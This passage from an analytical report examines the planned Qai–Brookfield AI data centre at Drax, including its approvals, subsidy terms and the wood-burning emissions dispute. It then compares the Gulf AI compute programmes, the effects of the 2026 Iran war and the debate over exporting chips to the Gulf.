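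- **Planning permission.** In early November Drax was preparing its first application and expected to begin consulting the public that month. It says the plan fits the criteria of the government's new Data Centre Covenant, which offers faster planning and grid access to operators that meet conditions on electricity bills, jobs and the environment.
- **Regulatory and network approvals.** These come from the government and the grid operator.
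- **An anchor tenant.** Radiant is to secure customers before construction starts. The partners have not named any.
- **Final investment decisions.** Each partner has to make its own, so any one of them can still stop phase one.
- **Government consent for phase two.** Drax needs this before it can divert electricity to the data centre under its new subsidy contract.

US export licences are not among the published conditions, although they would be essential for a similar site in Qatar.

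The subsidy contract, which Drax signed in November 2025, runs from April 2027 to March 2031 and supports about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Under the contract, Drax can request permission to use up to 500 MW for a data centre. The government and the Low Carbon Contracts Company, the public body that manages such contracts, would then consider value for consumers, energy security and sustainability.

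Energy security may be the hardest of these tests. The government offered the subsidy mainly because it wanted a secure supply and considered wood cheap compared with gas, according to Argus Media. Drax can raise its output when the wind drops, but 500 MW promised to a data centre would not be available to homes then unless the data centre agreed to cut its use. Such an agreement would probably improve Drax's chances.

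If the government refuses, phase two might only be delayed, because the contract and its restrictions end in March 2031. Drax would then have to run the station without the subsidy, and the data centre would have to pay enough to make that worthwhile. Drax's chief executive, Will Gardiner, told Bloomberg that phases two and three would secure the station's future "for another 50 years".

### The objection to burning wood

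Environmental groups want to prevent that long future. In October 2025 the think tank Green Alliance (2025) argued that the government's promise to end "unabated" biomass power (burning wood without carbon capture) in 2031 would be meaningless if Drax could supply a data centre for another decade or more. Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs have also objected. Sir Roger Gale, a Conservative, accused Drax of "sleight of hand" for calling its electricity clean (Byline Times' *Keir Starmer's Government Allows UK's Biggest Polluter to Power AI* (2026)).

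In May 2026, 78 environmental groups wrote to 108 companies with data-centre interests in Britain and asked them not to work with Drax. According to the letter, three quarters of Drax's pellets come from the southeastern United States, and some of the wood comes from clear-cut mature hardwood forests. Biofuelwatch's *Nearly 80 environmental organisations call on data centre companies* (2026) summarises the letter and adds that a data centre would let Drax burn much more wood than the new subsidy will pay for.

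The campaign now also targets the venture's partners. In an Action Network petition, *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*, the Stop Burning Trees Coalition calls on Brookfield, Radiant and Qai to withdraw. The coalition claims that the project would need 4.9 million tonnes of wood a year and release another 8.6 million tonnes of carbon. It credits both figures to an analysis by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, but doesn't give the analysis's title, date or assumptions. When the May letter came out, NRDC's Matt Williams said less specifically that a data centre at Drax would burn "millions of tonnes of trees every year".

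The subsidy contract provides a rough check on the figures. It covers about 3.2 million tonnes of pellets a year, according to Biofuelwatch's *Drax report 2026* (2026), which works out at around 0.53 million tonnes per TWh. The table applies this rate to a data centre that draws its full power all year, and uses the petition's ratio of emissions to wood.

| | Electricity per year | Wood per year | Emissions per year |
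|---|---|---|---|
| Phase two, 500 MW | 4.4 TWh | 2.3 million tonnes | 4.1 million tonnes |
| 1 GW, all from wood | 8.8 TWh | 4.7 million tonnes | 8.2 million tonnes |
| The petition's figures | Not given | 4.9 million tonnes | 8.6 million tonnes |

The petition's figures are therefore plausible for a finished site of about 1 GW that runs entirely on wood. They are about double what they should be for phase two, and they do not apply to phase one, which would use grid power. The 8.6 million tonnes must be carbon dioxide, although the coalition wrote "carbon", because wood is only about half carbon and 4.9 million tonnes of it cannot release 8.6 million tonnes of carbon.

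Whether these emissions would be "additional" depends on whether they are compared with Drax's recent emissions or with what it would emit without the data centre. Argus Media's figures imply that Drax has recently produced roughly 10 to 12 TWh a year from wood. The subsidised 6 TWh and phase two's 4.4 TWh add up to 10.4 TWh, so phase two would keep wood burning near its recent level when the lower subsidy would otherwise reduce it. The critics are right that this means burning more wood than without the data centre, unless Drax would have sold the same electricity to the grid without a subsidy. The new contract does not limit how much wood Drax can burn.

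Drax's defence of wood power predates the petition and does not address its figures. The company argues that its power is carbon-neutral because new trees will reabsorb the carbon, a claim that NRDC's *United Kingdom Hands Billions More in Subsidies to Drax for Tree-Burning Bioenergy* describes and rejects. It also says it uses residual wood, which Biofuelwatch disputes. International accounting rules help Drax because they count the carbon where the trees are felled, not where the wood is burned. But trees take decades to grow back, and the carbon dioxide stays in the air until then. The energy think tank Ember put the station's emissions at 14.1 million tonnes in 2025, making it the largest single source in Britain on that measure.

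Drax's other answer is carbon capture. Supporters of the failed Growth Zone bid promised equipment that would capture at least 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the station's chimneys, nearly as much as the petition attributes to the data centre. That would address much of the climate objection, but not the one about forests. Drax has not built the equipment, and the new subsidy contract does not require it to capture any carbon.

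## Qatar's place in the Gulf's competition to host AI computing

Qatar's main rivals as a host for AI data centres are the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Each has plans roughly ten times the size of what the joint venture's $20 billion could pay for. Qatar has partly caught up with them on access to American chips, but not on capacity or customers.

### Why Gulf states want to host compute

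Oil and gas made the Gulf states rich, and their governments want another source of income before demand declines. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026), a researcher at the Middle East Institute in Washington, described their AI investment as a hedge against that decline. Soliman also sees a political motive, since a country that sells both energy and compute would have more bargaining power.

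The Gulf states' strongest offer is electricity. Soliman argues that energy will limit the growth of AI more than chips will, and that the Gulf can power large sites sooner than Europe can with its strained grids. Qatar could probably generate enough power, though chips were a real limit there until Washington agreed in November 2026 to let more of them in. Power is also limited in the UAE, where the campus planned in Abu Dhabi could, at full size, use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

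Gulf states also have government money, empty land and fast permits. Their sovereign wealth funds can pay for early work without waiting for a bank loan. The government usually controls the land, the power company and the permits, so a developer can settle terms with it alone, while Drax has to negotiate with several British bodies. The region's position between Europe, Asia and Africa also reduces network delay for users on all three continents.

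Heat is the main natural disadvantage. Cooling takes electricity and often water, and Soliman reports that Saudi data centres used 15 billion litres of water in a year. Water recycling and desalination can help, but both raise costs.

The region's plans also far exceed forecasts. Soliman estimates that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar are planning 8 to 10 GW of AI capacity. In the same primer, total data centre capacity in the six Gulf Cooperation Council states, including non-AI facilities, is forecast to reach only 3.3 GW by 2030. If that forecast is right, most of the planned capacity will come after 2030 or not at all.

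### The three programmes compared

The UAE has the Gulf's most advanced programme. Its national AI company, G42, was founded in 2018 and is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank.

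Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete. Buildings need working chips before their capacity counts as running, but this progress is well ahead of anything in Qatar.

Saudi Arabia's Humain belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. It hopes to build 6 GW by 2034, according to The Week's *GCC's AI infra push*. What it has started is much smaller, though the list grew quickly in the second half of 2026:

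- In August, Humain enlarged a contract with the Saudi firm Al-Moammar from 50 MW to 250 MW, to be built in phases (Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reported the award).
- By September, Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
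- Later that month, Humain chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes the arrangement as "early contractor involvement", which usually means that the contractor helps with the design before the two sides fix a price.
- In October, the cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, as Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported. Oxagon is part of Neom, so this is probably the DataVolt site.
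- The same month, Humain announced up to 84 MW of new NVIDIA systems. An unnamed US customer will take 50 MW of that, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Some of these projects may overlap, since the NVIDIA systems need data centers to house them. Adding up the megawatts could therefore overstate the total.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
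|---|---|---|---|
| National AI company | G42 (2018) | Humain (May 2025) | Qai (December 2025) |
| Planned capacity | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE (May 2025) | 6 GW by 2034 (goal as of December 2025) | No published total; $20 billion would buy roughly 530 to 600 MW, at home and abroad |
| Running capacity, late 2026 | No confirmed figure for the campus; buildings for 200 MW complete (December) | No clear figure for Humain | 18 MW at MEEZA, only partly for AI; Qai's share unpublished |
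| US permission for chips | Up to 35,000 for G42 (November 2025); no licence needed for approved companies (July 2026) | Up to 35,000 for Humain (November 2025) | Up to 100,000 for Qai and 200,000 for sites that US companies operate, through 2028 (November 2026) |
| Foreign partners | OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco, SoftBank, Microsoft | NVIDIA, xAI, AirTrunk, Nebius | Brookfield |
| Money pledged | $30 billion for Stargate UAE (as of September 2026); $7.9 billion from Microsoft (November 2025) | $3 billion with AirTrunk (October 2025); $667 million of signed financing (November 2026) | $20 billion, at home and abroad (December 2025) |

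The pledges don't all cover the same things. In December 2025 Analysys Mason put the investment in Stargate UAE at $8 billion to $10 billion, about a third of the $30 billion that Reuters later reported for the same gigawatt. The lower figure probably leaves out the chips. Humain's tender for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh supports this reading. Its estimated value for engineering and construction is $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). That is $10 million per MW, which matches the top of Analysys Mason's range. Humain's $3 billion plan with AirTrunk, a data-centre operator that Blackstone backs, would pay for about three times as much capacity if it covered only buildings as it would if it also covered chips.

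Humain has a signed loan from the Saudi infrastructure fund Infra (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)), which is stronger evidence of funding than a pledge. Neither Qai nor Brookfield has announced a signed loan for the joint venture.

The three countries rank differently on access to chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that the US authorised up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for each of G42 and Humain in November 2025. The UAE has since moved ahead. Under the July 2026 rules that Freifeld described, the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and approved American companies, including Amazon and xAI, can import AI chips without a licence. Qatar still needs US authorisation, but Qai's maximum is almost three times Humain's.

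Humain's NVIDIA plan helps estimate how much computing capacity such permissions allow. It covers about 27,000 chips in 84 MW, or 3.1 kW per chip, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 110 MW, less than 2% of Humain's 6 GW goal. Humain has said it wants to buy 600,000 chips, so it will need much broader permission. Qai's 100,000 chips would use about 310 MW at the same rate, close to the top of the range estimated earlier from NVIDIA's rack specifications.

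### A late start and a partly different route

Qatar was late mainly in building computing capacity. Its computing research institute dates from 2010 and its national AI strategy from 2019, and Google Cloud opened data centres in Doha in 2023. Qai launched seven years after G42 but only seven months after Humain. At the time, The Week asked whether Qai could catch up and noted that it first needed licences to import chips. The November 2026 agreement has removed much of that obstacle.

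The consultancy Oxford Insights also ranked Qatar behind Saudi Arabia and the UAE for government AI readiness in 2025. Qatar came 54th in the world, Saudi Arabia 15th and the UAE 19th. The index measures how prepared governments are to use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about data centres.

Qatar's approach is hard to distinguish from its neighbours'. It brought in an outside manager, Brookfield, but Humain also works with AirTrunk, and G42 leads a consortium with American companies. Qatar is building abroad as well as at home, but so is the UAE, which agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres as part of its chip deal with Washington.

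The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building their largest sites at home, while Qatar's joint venture with Brookfield is further along at Drax in England than in Qatar. Brookfield also has a broader role than a typical contractor or technology partner, because it is to raise money for the venture in both places.

The lack of customers is a bigger weakness. Qai and Brookfield have not named an anchor tenant anywhere. OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of compute, is a partner in Stargate UAE. Humain has Nebius and its unnamed American customer, as well as a plan for a 500 MW data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. The chip agreement may bring American cloud companies to Qatar, but they could rent from other landlords.

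Qatar has a second route into AI computing abroad through the telecoms company Ooredoo. The Qatari government owns most of Ooredoo, but the company has its own stock market listing and management. In August 2026 it announced Zankore, an AI cloud business in Indonesia backed by NVIDIA, Nokia and Ooredoo's Indonesian affiliate. Ooredoo holds 49% and is committing an initial $800 million over five years, according to *Qatar’s Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform* (Hancock, 2026). Hancock does not name Qai or Brookfield as backers.

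Zankore will initially rent space from several data-centre operators and sell access to the chips inside. It already has customers for about 200 MW, which it plans to bring into service in the first half of 2027, and it wants contracts for 1 GW within three years. Lining up customers first is less risky than building and then looking for tenants. If Zankore, which is Qatari-backed, meets its 2027 date, it will be supplying far more compute in Indonesia than MEEZA does in Doha, and will be doing so about a year before Drax opens.

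Zankore's financial forecasts are ambitious. The partners expect about $13 billion of revenue over five years, or $2.6 billion a year on average. That is about 40 times the annual rate of the affiliate's existing AI cloud business, which took in $33 million in the first half of 2026. The affiliate's $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion of contracted future revenue makes rapid growth believable, but it is only about a tenth of the five-year forecast.

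### How the 2026 war changed the case

Gulf states had long advertised themselves as safe places to invest. That became harder after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to the Reuters story *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

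In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

The March attack on Qatar's Ras Laffan affects the joint venture mainly by reducing state revenue from gas exports. But Ras Laffan also has plants that process gas for domestic use, so a worse attack there could cut electricity to data centres.

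The UAE is changing its design in response. Four of Reuters' sources said the 5 GW project would now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 said work was going as planned but that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how much time they would add.

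Qatar would find it harder to spread out its data centres. It is a small, flat country across the Gulf from Iran, with no mountains to build into, and any site is within range of the same weapons. Protecting one or two large data centres with air defences may be more practical, but the potential loss is large because a single building could hold much of Qai's multibillion-dollar chip allotment.

The risk of war may affect the joint venture most by raising its financing costs. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so lenders will probably ask for separate cover or a guarantee from QIA.

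Some customers and builders still accept the risk of working in the region. Since the attacks, Nebius has signed up for Neom, Humain has found its American customer, and Syntys has broken ground in Qatar. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, told Hancock in August that its data-centre business was going "full speed ahead" despite the geopolitical situation. Neom may benefit from being on the Red Sea, much farther from Iran than Doha or Abu Dhabi. These examples don't show how much extra companies charge for the risk or how many others stayed away.

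Qai and Brookfield included foreign projects in their December 2025 announcement, two months before the war began, so the war cannot be why the joint venture decided to build abroad. The war could have made an English site more attractive, but it is unclear whether it influenced the choice of Drax. Drax's land and grid connection would be good reasons to build there even in peacetime.

### The dispute over sending chips to the Gulf

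Supporters of exporting advanced chips to the Gulf argue that it binds these states to American technology. Soliman calls the result "compute-for-alignment". Supporters expect a country that runs its AI on American chips and cloud software to follow American security rules and have less reason to buy from China. The UAE provides some evidence for this, since it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology.

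The Trump administration takes a similar position, and the war seems to have strengthened it. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told The National (2026) in June that "current events" made the AI partnership with the UAE more meaningful. Freifeld linked July's looser chip rules to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. So although the war made Gulf data centres more dangerous to own, it also made it easier to get chips for them, at least in the UAE.

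Soliman adds that Gulf states could pursue their plans with Chinese help if Washington refused. But the primer describes this path as longer and more complex. That weakens the argument, because if China is a poor substitute, the United States can insist on strict conditions with less risk that Gulf states will turn to China.

The critics mainly fear that chips, or access to them, will reach China. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, complained in May 2025 that nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would prevent this. In November 2026 Schumer urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. Hancock reported that the upheaval at NVIDIA after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down had given such lawmakers new arguments. One of the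 bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location.

Location checks would help prevent smuggling, which is already difficult with the newest systems because a full rack weighs more than a tonne. They would do little to stop a Chinese customer from renting the chips remotely under another company's name, a risk that the US agreement with Qatar addresses separately. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that NVIDIA is likely to honour its Gulf contracts and focus more on compliance.

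Physical security is a separate objection, and the war has made it much stronger. Soliman replied in March 2026 that compute is easier to recover than oil infrastructure, because operators can move work to other data centres and the planned capacity is spread over many sites. But the long disruption at Amazon suggests recovery can be slow. The original plan for Abu Dhabi also put 5 GW on one campus, and the UAE began to spread that capacity out only after the attacks. Moving work is especially awkward for Qai, which is selling compute to businesses that want their data to stay in Qatar.

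Other critics worry about giving undemocratic governments power over AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that such a government could in principle seize the data centres on its territory and use the AI systems in them. Amodei considered this a smaller danger than China's own AI development. (QIA is an investor in Anthropic.)

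The leverage argument is fairly weak when applied to Qatar alone and stronger for a 5 GW campus in the UAE that large American AI companies depend on. Analysys Mason expects the world to have about 100 GW of AI data centres by 2030. Even if all 8 to 10 GW of the Gulf's planned capacity were built by then, it would make up no more than a tenth of the total, and Qai's 100,000 chips would be around 0.3%. The United States could also stop sending new chips after a seizure, though it could not easily take back those already delivered.

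A regional AI pact now addresses some of these concerns. On 15 November 2026, Qatar, the UAE and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and six other countries, as part of Pax Silica. The signatories set out a "common understanding" of which AI technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). They also proposed five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. One aim is to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

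Saudi Arabia is not among the ten signatories of Pax Silica. Qatar's chip agreement came eight days after the signing, so the two may be connected, but the UAE had won its easier terms four months before the pact existed. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but acknowledges critics' complaints that it is non-binding and unfocused. The pact's common understanding and working groups will not stop a determined smuggler. The conditions the United States attaches to its chip exports will matter more for Qatar, because it can withhold the next shipment if Qai breaks them.
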